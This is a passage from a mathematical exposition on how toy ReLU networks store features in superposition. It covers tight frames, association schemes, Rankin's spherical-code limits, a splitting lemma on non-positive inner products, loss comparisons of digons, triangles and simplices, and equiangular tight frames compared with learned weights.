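For unit vectors, the eigenvalue is the reciprocal of the fraction D. Lengthening all the vectors by the same factor changes the eigenvalue but not D. The best pentagon in the one-active limit has vectors of length 1.170, which raises its eigenvalue to about 3.42 and leaves D at 2/5.

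The argument explains why the values are fractions, but not why the fractions are simple. A group of 77 features could share 30 dimensions as a single tight frame and get 30/77 each. The algebra applies equally to a group of two and a group of 77. The numerators and denominators are small because the groups are small, and the small group size must come from the ReLU and training.

A fraction also does not identify a shape, because every tight frame of r equal-length vectors in q dimensions gives q/r, and there are usually infinitely many such frames. For example, four unit vectors in the plane can form two perpendicular pairs, with the second pair rotated from the first by some angle. Each pair has the identity as its frame operator, so the four vectors together have F = 2I whatever the angle.

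| Angle between the pairs | Arrangement | Frame potential | D of each feature | ReLU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Two directions, each holding two features | 8 | 1/2 | 4/3 |
| 90° | One digon, and two features in one direction | 8 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 180° | Two digons | 8 | 1/2 | 0 |

At 0° the network can't distinguish the two features in each direction, but at 180° it recovers all four perfectly if only one is active at a time. The dimensionality is the same in both cases because reversing a feature vector changes the sign of its overlaps but leaves F, the frame potential and every Dᵢ unchanged.

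### How close trained networks come to m

All of this depends on the sum of the dimensionalities equaling or nearly equaling m, as it did in the 3,200 networks that Ivanov and colleagues trained. W kept its full rank at every sparsity, so the slight shortfall at high sparsity comes entirely from the gaps ℓᵢ − Dᵢ and not from unused dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues trace the shortfall to a small number of features spread over several eigenspaces. They also prove a limit on how much leverage such features can hold. If the sum is within 1 percent of m, for example, the features whose D is at least 10 percent below their leverage score hold at most 10 percent of the total leverage.

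A sum close to m is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because independent random unit vectors can also produce one. For n such vectors in m dimensions, the dimensionalities add up to about nm/(n + m − 1). With 1,024 vectors in 16 dimensions, as in the narrowest of these networks, that is 15.8, or 98.6 percent of m, before any training. With the same number of vectors in 512 dimensions, it is only about 342, or 67 percent. A sum near m is therefore evidence about the effect of training only in the wide networks.

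The second reason is that the sum responds only weakly to mixing. By another bound in the same paper, a vector spread over eigenvalues between λ₋ and λ₊ has a D that falls short of its leverage score by a fraction of at most

((λ₊ − λ₋)/(λ₊ + λ₋))²

For a vector split between a digon's eigenvalue of 2 and a triangle's eigenvalue of 3/2, this is (1/7)², or about 2 percent. If all of a network's eigenvalues were in that range, its sum would be at least about 98 percent of m, even if no feature vector were confined to a single eigenspace.

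Ivanov and colleagues also tested this more directly on all 3,276,800 feature vectors. They measured how much of each vector's squared length lay in its main eigenspace, then checked whether D was proportional to squared length within each cluster of features, with slope 1/λ, as it must be if the vectors are eigenvectors. The fit depended strongly on sparsity. Features stayed close to single eigenspaces at lower sparsity and were more spread out at high sparsity. This is a little awkward for the theory because the more crowded shapes, such as the pentagon, appear at high sparsity, so the exact fractions there are best treated as approximations.

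### Is the classification complete?

Ivanov and colleagues use association schemes to name the shape of a group. An association scheme sorts pairs of objects into classes in a regular way. The pairs of corners of a pentagon, for example, fall into three classes: a corner with itself, two neighbours, and two corners that are not neighbours. These classes are regular in that any two neighbouring corners have no neighbour in common, and any two that are not neighbours have exactly one.

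Let A₁ be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere, and let A₂ do the same for distinct corners that are not neighbours. The Gram matrix of a pentagon of unit vectors is then approximately

I + 0.31A₁ − 0.81A₂

The matrices I, A₁ and A₂ share a set of eigenspaces, called strata, because the counts are regular. Any linear combination of the three matrices multiplies every vector in a given stratum by the same number. The paper tests for a group's shape by checking whether the eigenspaces of its Gram matrix match the strata of a known scheme.

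A simplex has the simplest scheme, with only two classes, "same corner" and "different corner". One stratum contains the lists with all entries equal, and the other contains the lists whose entries add up to zero. The Gram matrix multiplies lists in the first stratum by 0, which means the simplex's vectors add up to zero. It multiplies lists in the second by (q + 1)/q.

Ivanov and colleagues overstate their result when they say it gives a complete description of the geometries learned in the toy model. They observe that the sum is near m and then assume that it equals m, without deriving this from the training loss. They also show that the eigenspaces of a suitably symmetrical tight frame stay still under gradient descent. But this doesn't establish that the arrangement is stable, since a ball balanced on top of a hill also stays still, and the argument starts from an arrangement that already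 has the symmetry. They present stability under gradient descent as a hypothesis.

Equal eigenvalues are a more basic obstacle. Suppose a network of 30 dimensions holds 60 features as 30 separate digons. Its frame operator is 2I, which has a single eigenspace of 30 dimensions, so sorting the features by eigenvalue puts all 60 into one cluster and doesn't identify the pairs. Many other tight frames of 60 vectors in 30 dimensions have the same frame operator, including ones in which every feature overlaps with many others. Finding the digons requires checking which inner products in the Gram matrix are zero. This case is common, since digons fill the network across a wide range of sparsities.

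Association schemes only partly solve the problem, because the Gram matrix of a tight frame has only two distinct eigenvalues, λ and 0. From these eigenvalues and their multiplicities we can find q and r, but nothing more about the shape. The directions of the eigenspaces determine the shape, and they contain the same information as the individual inner products, up to an overall scale. We can therefore use the test to confirm that a group is a pentagon once we have its Gram matrix, but not to predict that training will produce one.

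A tight frame of q + 1 features in q dimensions need not be a simplex, although the paper's main text claims that it must be. For example, reversing one of the triangle's three vectors leaves the frame operator at 3/2 times the identity and each feature's D at 2/3, but two of the three pairs now have an inner product of +1/2, and the ReLU energy rises from 0 to 1/3. The paper's formal corollary avoids the error by requiring the vectors to sum to zero. For other shapes, Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a tight frame doesn't determine the arrangement.

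If a network uses up its capacity, its features form orthogonal tight frames. In many cases, the inner products within those frames match those of a familiar symmetrical shape.

### Why symmetrical shapes are tight

The familiar shapes are tight because of their symmetry, which also explains why uniform polytopes keep turning up in a subject about frames.

Let g be a rotation or reflection that carries a set of vectors onto itself. It may swap the vectors around, but the set as a whole stays the same, and so does the sum of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. In symbols, gFgᵀ = F, or equivalently gF = Fg. Now suppose v is an eigenvector with Fv = λv. Then

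F(gv) = g(Fv) = λ(gv)

so gv is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Every symmetry of the shape therefore carries each eigenspace of F onto itself.

A group of symmetries is irreducible if the only subspaces it preserves are the origin and the whole space. The rotations of an equilateral triangle are an example, since a turn of 120 degrees moves every line through the centre to a different line. If the group is irreducible, an eigenspace of F can't be smaller than the whole space, so F is a multiple of the identity and the vectors form a tight frame.

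If the symmetries can also carry any vector to any other, the vectors form a single orbit, so they all have the same length and each feature gets exactly q/r of a dimension. This covers the digon, all regular polygons, the simplices and the cube. For a tegum product, the argument applies to each factor separately. The symmetries of the triangular bipyramid preserve its axis, so they are not irreducible in three dimensions. But the triangle's symmetries are irreducible in its plane, and the digon's are irreducible on the axis because it is one-dimensional.

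A uniform polytope does not always form a tight frame. A triangular prism with square sides is uniform, since its symmetries carry any corner to any other. But they all keep the axis through its two triangles in place, so the eigenvalue of F along that axis can differ from the eigenvalue across it. With edges of length 1, F has eigenvalue 3/2 along the axis and 1 in the two perpendicular directions. Each corner's dimensionality is about 0.480, and the six add up to 2.88 instead of 3. Shortening the prism along its axis until the eigenvalues match makes the frame tight and raises each dimensionality to 1/2, but the sides are then no longer square. The square antiprism also has an axis that its symmetries keep in place, which is why only one distance between its squares gives exactly 3/8.

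Symmetry in the data doesn't guarantee symmetry in the weights, since a network trained on identical features can still put some in triangles and others in digons.

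## Spherical codes and how many features fit without positive interference

The effect of the ReLU depends on the signs of the inner products, which frame theory ignores. We therefore need a theory that accounts for signs to find out how many features a network can store with no positive interference.

A spherical code is a finite set of points on a sphere. *Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres* describes a code by its dimension, its number of points and an upper bound t on the inner product between any two different points. *Order and disorder in energy minimization* (2010) defines an optimal code as one with the largest possible minimum distance for its number of points. Such a code also has the smallest possible maximum inner product, because the inner product of two points on a sphere falls as the distance between them grows. On the unit sphere, a distance of √2 corresponds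 to a right angle.

### Rankin's limits

Rankin, in *The Closest Packing of Spherical Caps in n Dimensions* (1955), studied how many equal caps fit on a sphere without overlapping. Two caps with an angular radius of 45 degrees touch when their centres are 90 degrees apart. At that radius, then, Rankin's problem is to find the largest set of unit vectors with no positive inner product. His results for N unit vectors in m dimensions are:

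| Number of vectors | Lowest possible value of the largest inner product | In three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to m + 1 | −1/(N − 1) | −1/3 for four vectors |
| m + 2 to 2m | 0 | 0 for five or six vectors |
| More than 2m | Above 0 | At least 0.117 for seven vectors |

The first row follows from an identity that *Majorization and minimal energy on spheres* (2020) uses for the same purpose. The inner products of all the vectors, counting each vector with itself, add up to |Σwᵢ|², which can't be negative. Each of the N vectors has inner product 1 with itself, so the other N(N − 1) inner products must average at least −1/(N − 1). The largest is at least the average, and equals it only if every pair has the same inner product, which makes the arrangement a regular simplex. A regular simplex of N points needs N − 1 dimensions, so one fits in m dimensions only if N is at most m + 1.

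What happens next is abrupt. In three dimensions the best value jumps from −1/3 for four vectors to 0 for five, and the sixth vector then fits at no further cost. A smooth formula due to Tóth, which Casazza and Haas (2016), in *On the Rigidity of Geometric and Spectral Properties of Grassmannian Frames*, quote for the ordinary sphere, misses the jump. It gives the exact optimum for three, four and six points, but for five it gives a lower bound of −0.148, which no arrangement reaches. (It is also the source of the 0.117 in the table.)

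Kuperberg's *An extremum property characterizing the n-dimensional regular cross-polytope* restates the jump as a problem about packing balls. In m dimensions, the smallest spherical container for m + 2 balls of radius 1 has radius 1 + √2, and 2m such balls fit inside it. So in three dimensions, a container just big enough for five balls also holds a sixth.

### Why the limit is 2m

The proof is by induction on the dimension. In one dimension, the vectors are numbers. Two nonzero numbers have a negative product only if their signs differ, so at most two nonzero numbers can have negative pairwise products.

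Now suppose the limit in m − 1 dimensions is 2(m − 1). Take a set of vectors in m dimensions with no positive inner products, and pick one of them, u, of length 1. We can write each of the others as

w = −au + w′

where w′ is at right angles to u. The number a can't be negative, because w · u isn't positive. For any two of these vectors,

w′₁ · w′₂ = w₁ · w₂ − a₁a₂ ≤ 0

so the nonzero w′ also have no positive inner products. They lie in m − 1 dimensions, which means there are at most 2m − 2 of them. If w′ is zero, w points exactly opposite to u, and only one vector in the set can do that. Adding this vector and u itself gives 2m.

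A set of 2m unit vectors must therefore contain the opposite of each of its members. For any opposite pair u and −u, every other vector has no positive inner product with either, so it is at right angles to both. The only such set consists of m opposite pairs, or digons, at right angles to each other. This arrangement is a cross-polytope, which is a square in two dimensions and an octahedron in three.

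### The splitting lemma

Between m + 2 and 2m vectors there is more freedom, but not much. Musin (2016), in *Graphs and spherical two-distance sets*, restates a theorem that Kuperberg published in 2007, in a paper on packing balls in a spherical container. If m + k unit vectors have no positive inner products, with k between 2 and m, the space splits into k subspaces at right angles, each containing one more vector than it has dimensions. Musin then refines the theorem by splitting off any part that is itself at right angles to the rest. The refined version is the useful one for feature vectors:

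Vectors with no positive inner products fall into mutually orthogonal groups. In each group the vectors are either linearly independent or have exactly one linear dependence, whose coefficients are all positive.

(A linear dependence is a weighted sum of the vectors that equals zero, with weights that aren't all zero. We count two dependences as the same if one is a multiple of the other.)

To prove it, join two vectors with a line whenever their inner product is negative. Vectors in different connected clusters then have inner product zero, so the clusters are the orthogonal groups. Suppose one group has a dependence. Move the terms with negative coefficients to the other side of the equation, so that both sides have positive coefficients:

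z = Σ aᵢwᵢ = Σ bⱼwⱼ

No vector appears on both sides, so none of the terms aᵢbⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ) is positive. These terms sum to the squared length of z, so z must be zero. Each nonempty side is therefore a linear dependence with only positive coefficients.

Let P be the set of vectors on such a side. Taking the inner product of Σaᵢwᵢ = 0 with any vector outside P gives terms that are zero or negative and add up to zero, so every term is zero. The outside vector is therefore at right angles to all of P. Since the group is connected, it has no vectors outside P. Every dependence in the group therefore involves all its vectors, with coefficients of a single sign. If there were two dependences that weren't multiples of each other, we could subtract a multiple of one from the other to remove one vector and keep some of the rest, which we have just ruled out.

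Musin gives the example of a right-angled triangle with corners at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The first two corners form a digon, which is a dependent group, and the third forms an independent group by itself.

The lemma also proves the middle row of Rankin's table. If every inner product is negative, all the vectors are in one group with at most one linear dependence, so there are at most m + 1 of them.

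### What follows for the toy model

If all feature vectors have unit length, all biases are zero and no two vectors have a positive inner product, every output is correct when at most one feature is active. These conditions are also necessary. An active feature's output equals its input x for every x between 0 and 1 only if its vector has length 1 and its bias is 0. With zero biases, the other outputs are then zero only if no two vectors have a positive inner product. A network can therefore bring the one-active loss to zero for up to 2m features, but no more.

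We get orthogonal groups here without assuming them. A dependent group spans one dimension fewer than it has vectors, so if N features span all m dimensions, there must be exactly N − m dependent groups. Elhage and colleagues suggested that networks form tegum products because having many features interfere at once could greatly increase the loss. In the sparse limit, more than m + 1 features must split into orthogonal groups, because a single group can't hold them all without positive interference.

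The count also limits the size of the groups, which the frame operator left open. With 45 features in 30 dimensions there are 15 dependent groups, so they average at most three features each. With 60 features there are 30 groups of two. (With 31 features, on the other hand, one enormous simplex is still possible.)

Each dependent group has a blind spot, an input in which all of its features are active but h = 0, as for a blank input. Such an input exists because the group's dependence has positive coefficients. Shi and colleagues work this out for the triangle, where if all three features have the same value, their vectors cancel and no decoder can detect them. In the ideal arrangement, storing N − m features beyond the first m creates N − m of these blind spots.

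The values of D at or above 1/2 have a simple explanation too. Fix a feature i of unit length and let its inner products with the other unit vectors be −aⱼ. Consider the vector y = Σaⱼwⱼ, summed over the others. Since those vectors have no positive inner products with one another, |y|² is at most Σaⱼ². The inner product of y with wᵢ is −Σaⱼ², and it can't be larger in size than the length of y. Hence

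(Σaⱼ²)² ≤ |y|² ≤ Σaⱼ²

so Σaⱼ² is at most 1, and

Dᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σaⱼ²) ≥ 1/2

For unit vectors, any dimensionality below 1/2 is therefore evidence of positive interference. The pentagon (2/5) and the square antiprism (3/8) fall below 1/2, but the digon, triangle and tetrahedron do not.

### Five features in three dimensions

The lemma reduces the search for arrangements of five features in three dimensions to a short count. Five features can't fit in a plane, which holds at most four, so they span all three dimensions and contain exactly two dependent groups, each taking up at least one dimension.

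Only two kinds of arrangement are possible. If the two groups use all three dimensions, one is a digon and the other has three vectors in a plane. This family includes the triangular bipyramid, the Thomson solution. If the groups use only two dimensions, both are digons, and the fifth feature lies alone in the remaining dimension. The result is a square pyramid, which is an octahedron with one corner missing.

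The triangle's three vectors only need to be at least 90 degrees apart, so angles of 90, 135 and 135 degrees work as well as three angles of 120. That triangle has dimensionalities of 1/2, 2/3 and 2/3, which add up to about 1.83 instead of 2, so it isn't a tight frame. If one angle widens to 180 degrees and the other two become 90, the triangle becomes a digon and a dedicated feature. A continuous path therefore joins the bipyramid and the square pyramid, and the one-active loss is zero along the whole path.

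Other energies are lower for some of these arrangements than for others. *Majorization and minimal energy on spheres* shows that, among points at least √2 apart, the minimizers of a family of energies consist of mutually orthogonal simplices. For 2m points, *Log-optimal (d+2)-configurations in d-dimensions* (2019) reports that the cross-polytope is the best arrangement under logarithmic repulsion. Unlike the ReLU energy, those energies keep changing as an angle widens past 90 degrees. Shi and colleagues note more generally that geometric bounds don't predict which arrangement training produces.

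### The cost of two active features

We have to look at inputs with two active features to break the tie. Elhage and colleagues left the terms for less sparse inputs to the reader. The two-active term is easy to derive if we assume that the features are independent and equally important, with values uniform between 0 and 1, that their vectors have unit length and no two of them have a positive inner product, and that the biases are zero.

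Let the two active features have values x and y and inner product −c. The first output is ReLU(x − cy) when it should be x. If x is larger than cy, the output is too low by cy. Otherwise the ReLU sets it to zero and the error is x. The squared error is therefore the square of whichever is smaller, x or cy. Averaging over x for a fixed y gives

(cy)³/3 + (1 − cy)(cy)² = c²y² − (2/3)c³y³

and averaging over y gives c²/3 − c³/6. The second output has the same average error. Inactive features receive only zero or negative interference, which the ReLU removes, so the cost of the pair is

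(2c² − c³)/3

To compare shapes, we add this up over all the pairs in a group. Comparing whole groups is fair because there are always N − m dependent groups, whatever their shapes.

| Group | c | Pairs | Cost per pair | Cost of the group | Cost without the c³ term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digon | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Triangle | 1/2 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Tetrahedron | 1/3 | 6 | 0.062 | 0.370 | 0.444 |

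The digon is the cheapest of the three. For a regular simplex in q dimensions the cost is

1/3 + (q − 1)/(6q²)

so it is also cheaper than every larger simplex, although the very large ones come close. In the example of five features in three dimensions, two digons and a dedicated feature cost 0.667, and a digon and an equilateral triangle cost 0.708.

The digon's advantage comes from the c³ term, as the last column shows. Without it, the digon would have the highest loss. The term arises because an output can't fall below zero, so interference can at most erase the feature's value. This limit halves the digon's loss but reduces the triangle's by only a quarter and the tetrahedron's by only a sixth, because their weaker interference pushes fewer outputs to zero.

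The ranking therefore depends on how the feature values are distributed. If features are either on or off, two active features with inner product −c each have the output 1 − c, which is never negative, and the pair adds 2c² to the loss. Summed over all pairs, the loss is 2 for a digon, 1.5 for a triangle and 1.33 for a tetrahedron. If the explanation is right, a network trained on on-off features should tend to learn larger simplices rather than digons, so training one would be a fairly direct test.

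Adjusting the lengths and biases doesn't change the ranking when features are sparse enough. Changing a vector's squared length by a small amount δ adds about pδ² to the one-active loss and reduces the two-active loss by at most about p²δ. The best δ is therefore of order p, and it reduces the total loss by an amount of order p³, which is too small to change a ranking based on differences of order p².

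### Why triangles appear at all

This leaves the triangles and tetrahedra unexplained. Elhage and colleagues found it unsurprising that an equilateral triangle is the best way to store three identical features in two dimensions. But when they compared closed-form losses for that case, they considered only dropped features and antipodal pairs, not all three features in joint superposition.

The comparison is easy to complete for unit vectors and zero biases. A digon with a dedicated feature has a loss of p²/3. For the equilateral triangle, inputs with all three features active have an average loss of 0.5, which gives a total of

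0.375p² + 0.125p³

The digon does better than the triangle at every density, so inputs with three active features increase the triangle's disadvantage. If the triangle is ever the best arrangement of three features, it must be because of its lengths and biases.

With fully dense data, for example, a digon whose vectors have squared length 1/2 and whose biases are 1/2, placed beside a dedicated feature, has a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833. An equilateral triangle with squared lengths of 2/3 and the same biases has a loss of 0.0831, because the ReLU corrects a few outputs that would otherwise be negative. The order can therefore reverse, though the triangle's advantage here is tiny.

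Training may also leave triangles in place that aren't optimal. If we widen one angle of the equilateral triangle towards 180 degrees, keeping the other two equal, the two-active loss rises from 0.3750 to about 0.3751 when the angle is near 125 degrees, then falls to 0.333 at the digon. So the equilateral triangle is a local minimum of the two-active loss, which favours equal angles, unlike the one-active loss. The barrier is so low that the neglected terms could easily remove it or raise it. This calculation therefore doesn't show whether the triangles in trained networks are optimal or merely stuck at a local minimum.

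### The plateau at 1/2

The costs above suggest why digons fill the network over such a wide range of sparsities.

Suppose a network uses one dimension for a single feature and ignores another feature. Putting the ignored feature opposite the first adds p²/3 to the loss, but removes the loss from ignoring it, which is p/3 − p²/4 if the bias supplies the feature's average value. The change therefore lowers the total loss when p is below 4/7, and the same is true in every dimension that still holds a single feature. A network with plenty of features should therefore have a digon in every dimension once the data are moderately sparse. Longer or shorter vectors would shift the threshold somewhat.

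The process stops at 2m features, because the next one must create positive interference. If the biases are zero and the other vectors stay fixed, storing one more feature alongside m digons gives a higher loss than ignoring it, as with a fifth vector added to a square. Under these conditions, a network with 30 dimensions and 60 stored features cannot reduce its loss by adding a sixty-first on its own, even if 340 features remain unstored.

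Later experiments also find digons. In a toy model trained for *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), two pairs of feature vectors have cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. The paper shows why sign matters when recovering features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express activations as combinations of a few learned directions. Ignoring sign, one learned direction matched both members of a pair almost perfectly. But the autoencoder passes only positive values, so the direction was active on every sample containing one of the features and on none containing the other.

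*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports that as the bottleneck widens towards the size of the input, its networks switch from antipodal pairs to storing each feature at right angles to the rest. The inputs are correlated, so the lemma's comparison doesn't strictly apply, but the direction of the change is consistent with the number of dependent groups, N − m, which falls to zero when there are as many dimensions as features.

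## Equiangular frames and line packings compared with what the model learns

When a network stores two features in every dimension, each feature vector lies on the same line as another, which is the worst possible line packing. But *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some of the weights Elhage and colleagues obtained resemble the best line packings. Whether the learned vectors are closer to the best packing or the worst depends largely on how many features the network has to store and in how many dimensions.

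### Coherence and the Welch bound

The coherence of a set of unit vectors is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them:

μ = max abs(wᵢ · wⱼ), over all i ≠ j

Reversing a vector doesn't change the coherence μ, so μ depends only on the lines the vectors lie on. It is 0 when all the lines are perpendicular to each other and 1 when two of them coincide.

The frame potential gives a lower limit. It is the sum of n squared lengths, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) squared inner products, each at most μ². Since it can't be less than n²/m,

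n + n(n − 1)μ² ≥ n²/m

and rearranging gives the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

Datta and colleagues separate the two conditions for equality. The frame potential must be at its minimum, which makes the vectors a tight frame, and the squared inner products between different vectors must all be equal, which makes the lines equally far apart. A set that meets both conditions is an equiangular tight frame, or ETF.

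For m + 1 vectors in m dimensions, the bound is 1/m, which the regular simplex reaches. The triangle and the tetrahedron are therefore ETFs. A single digon is also an ETF, since two unit vectors in one dimension always have a coherence of 1. But two digons at right angles are not an ETF, because some of their inner products are −1 and others are 0.

### Why real ETFs are rare

An ETF in m dimensions has at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors. Each vector wᵢ gives a symmetric m-by-m matrix wᵢwᵢᵀ, and such a matrix has m(m + 1)/2 independent entries. Multiplying two of these matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives (wᵢ · wⱼ)², which is 1 when i = j and μ² otherwise. Because μ² < 1, the n-by-n matrix of these sums is invertible, so the n matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ are linearly independent and n can be at most m(m + 1)/2.

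*Packings in real projective spaces* (Fickus, Jasper and Mixon, 2017) explains that an ETF of n vectors in m dimensions has a Naimark complement, which is an ETF of n vectors in n − m dimensions. The size limit applies to the complement too. This rules out five vectors in three dimensions, because the complement would have five vectors in a plane, where the limit is three. The only ETFs left in three dimensions are the orthonormal basis, the tetrahedron and a set of six vectors.

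Whole-number conditions eliminate most of the other candidates. Take an ETF with more than m + 1 vectors and reverse some of them so that the first has a positive inner product with all the rest. Because the frame is tight, each of the others must then have a negative inner product with exactly

N = n/2 − 1 − (n/m − 2)/(2μ)

vectors. N has to be a whole number, and so does (n − 1)N/2, the number of negative pairs. In four dimensions the two size limits leave 8, 9 and 10 vectors. For 9 and 10, N is about 3.18 and 3.39. For 8 it is 3, but there would be 10.5 negative pairs. So four dimensions have no real ETF larger than the simplex.

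The same count rules out a real ETF with 60 vectors in 30 dimensions, the size of Elhage and colleagues' network on its plateau at 1/2. When n = 2m, N is m − 1 and the number of negative pairs is (2m − 1)(m − 1)/2, which isn't a whole number if m is even, as it is here.

The smallest real ETFs beyond the simplices have 6 vectors in three dimensions, 10 in five and 16 in six. Even fewer sets reach the limit of m(m + 1)/2 vectors in m dimensions. *The Core of a Grassmannian Frame* (Casazza, Campbell and Tran, 2022) lists examples in only 2, 3, 7 and 23 dimensions, with 3, 6, 28 and 276 vectors respectively.

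### The best packings where no ETF exists

A Grassmannian frame is a set of n unit vectors in m dimensions with the lowest possible coherence. If an ETF exists for the same n and m, the Grassmannian frame is an ETF. Casazza and Haas point out that Grassmannian frames exist for every n and m, unlike ETFs.

The best packing of n lines in the plane spaces them equally, 180/n degrees apart, which gives a coherence of cos(180°/n). In m dimensions, the orthoplex bound replaces the Welch bound once n exceeds m(m + 1)/2, and the coherence is then at least 1/√m. Four equally spaced lines in the plane reach this bound, with a coherence of 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

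The six lines with the lowest coherence in three dimensions are the diagonals joining opposite corners of an icosahedron, the solid with 20 triangular faces. They form an ETF with a coherence of 1/√5, or 0.447. Five lines can't have a lower coherence, as Haas and Casazza (2017) recount in *On the structures of Grassmannian frames*, so removing any one of the six leaves an optimal set of five. That set isn't tight, and its frame potential of 9 is higher than the triangular bipyramid's 8.5. The lowest coherence a tight frame of five vectors can have is 0.539. Minimizing coherence therefore conflicts with minimizing frame potential for five vectors in three dimensions, even without the ReLU.

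Optimal packings quickly become hard to find. Fickus, Jasper and Mixon needed computer algebra to prove that 1/3 is the lowest possible coherence for six lines in four dimensions. For eight lines in six dimensions, the coherence of the best known packing can't be written as a formula using roots. The toy model's problem is much easier for eight features in six dimensions, since placing them at the vertices of two tetrahedra at right angles leaves no positive interference.

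### Prediction and outcome

The clearest difference is for four features in two dimensions. With the four lines at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, two pairs are perpendicular and the other four pairs have inner products of ±0.707, which square to 1/2. The four vectors have a frame potential of 8, as do any two perpendicular pairs in the plane, including two digons.

The ReLU energy depends on which end of each line the feature vector occupies. With the vectors at the four angles above, three of the four nonzero inner products are positive. Reversing a vector changes the sign of exactly two of the four, so the number of positive inner products is always odd and is at best one.

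| Arrangement | Coherence | Frame potential | ReLU energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lines, vectors at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° | 0.707 | 8 | 1 |
| The same lines, vectors at 0°, 90°, 225° and 315° | 0.707 | 8 | 1/3 |
| Two digons | 1 | 8 | 0 |

An energy of 1/3 equals the loss from ignoring a feature, so with unit vectors and zero biases, the best line packing is no better than storing three features as a triangle and dropping the fourth. Longer vectors and negative biases would reduce the packing's loss, but not below that of two digons, whose one-active loss is already zero. Elhage and colleagues' network with two hidden dimensions formed two digons when it stored four features.

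The next table makes the same comparison for other small cases. All vectors have unit length, all biases are zero, and each line packing has its best choice of signs. Where several arrangements tie for the lowest energy, the table shows only one.

| Features and dimensions | Best line packing | Its coherence | Its ReLU energy | Lowest-energy arrangement | Its coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
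| 3 in 2 | Triangle | 0.5 | 0 | Triangle | 0.5 |
| 4 in 2 | Lines 45° apart | 0.707 | 0.333 | Two digons | 1 |
| 5 in 2 | Pentagon | 0.809 | 0.318 | Pentagon | 0.809 |
| 5 in 3 | Five icosahedron diagonals | 0.447 | 0.400 | Triangle and digon | 1 |
| 6 in 3 | Six icosahedron diagonals | 0.447 | 0.667 | Octahedron | 1 |
| 6 in 4 | Six equiangular lines | 0.333 | 0.296 | Two triangles | 0.5 |

The triangle is the only case in which an ETF has zero ReLU energy. Even there, the line packing doesn't determine the signs of the vectors, and zero ReLU energy doesn't imply a triangle, because a digon with a dedicated feature also has zero energy.

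The pentagon's agreement with line packing is partly accidental. Its coherence of 0.809 comes from pairs of non-adjacent corners, while all its ReLU energy comes from adjacent ones. If we keep the same five lines but point all the vectors into one half of the plane, the coherence is still 0.809, but the energy rises from 0.318 to 1.94.

The pentagon is an optimal line packing because it has an odd number of corners. The corners of any regular polygon with an odd number of sides lie on equally spaced lines, so the heptagon is optimal too. When the number of sides is even, opposite corners share a line and the coherence is 1. The square and hexagon are therefore the worst possible line packings, although Chen and colleagues found all four polygons as stationary points of the same loss.

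### Why larger ETFs have positive interference

For the octahedron and the six diagonals, the frame potential is 12 in both cases, so the whole difference in energy comes from the signs. Could a better choice of signs rescue the ETF? As in the proof of Rankin's first limit, the n² inner products can't add up to less than zero. In an ETF this means that, on average, a vector's negative inner products outnumber its positive ones by at most 1/μ. Each vector has n − 1 inner products with the others, so on average at least

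(n − 1 − 1/μ)/2

of them are positive. For the six diagonals this is 1.38, which requires at least five positive pairs among the fifteen. Five is achievable, by taking the ring of five corners around the top of the icosahedron together with the corner at the bottom.

The expression is zero only for a simplex. For larger ETFs it approaches half of all the inner products, because 1/μ grows much more slowly than n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves a stronger result, that the signs are roughly balanced for every vector with at most one exception. Its example of 50 features in 25 dimensions has a coherence of 1/7, and each feature has positive inner products with 21 others. The ReLU energy is about 7.1, as much as the loss from ignoring 21 of the 50 features. Arranging the 50 features as 25 digons gives zero ReLU energy.

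An equiangular tight frame (ETF) describes the features inside a single simplex group well, but it can't describe a network made up of several digons. Line packing counts an opposite pair of vectors as two copies of the same line, which it tries to avoid, but such a pair adds nothing to the one-active loss.

### Using both ends of each line

Line packing is still useful for networks with digons if each line holds two features. With a feature vector at each end, n lines with coherence μ hold 2n features. Opposite vectors have an inner product of −1, and all other pairs have inner products between −μ and μ. Doubling the number of features this way therefore doesn't raise the largest signed inner product above μ.

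For example, thirty digons in 30 dimensions form the best possible packing of 30 lines, with a coherence of 0, and each line holds two features. The octahedron holds six features on three lines in the same way. The icosahedron's six diagonals give its twelve corners, and the 28 equiangular lines in seven dimensions give 56 vectors, no two of which have an inner product above 1/3.

We can work out what such an arrangement would cost. Let c be the largest signed inner product, and assume it isn't negative. Give every vector a squared length of 1/(1 − c) and every feature a bias of −c/(1 − c), the settings that are perfect for on-off features. With one feature active at value x, all the other outputs are zero. The feature's own output is zero for x up to c, and (x − c)/(1 − c) above that. The error is x in the first range and c(1 − x)/(1 − c) in the second, so the average squared error is

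c³/3 + c²(1 − c)/3 = c²/3

This loss doesn't depend on how many neighbours a feature has. For the icosahedron it is 0.067 per feature, a fifth of the loss from ignoring one. In the sparse limit, storing twelve features this way has a total loss of 0.8, compared with 2 for storing six as an octahedron and ignoring six. The best settings can reduce the loss further. For the pentagon, the formula gives 0.032, while Chen and colleagues' optimum is 0.016.

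A low-coherence set of lines can therefore be a good starting point for storing more than 2m features, provided the features use both ends of each line. Training may not find such arrangements, however, and the icosahedron isn't among the shapes that Elhage and colleagues identified.

### When the sign stops mattering

Coherence ignores signs, which is appropriate for some networks and data. One example is a network with the cube activation that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner studied, if each feature is positive as often as it is negative. Reversing a feature vector then has the same effect as reversing the sign of that feature's value, so it can't change the loss.

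That symmetry alone doesn't favour ETFs. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analysed a model that computes a weighted sum of squared features, Σvᵢxᵢ², using fewer squaring neurons than features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

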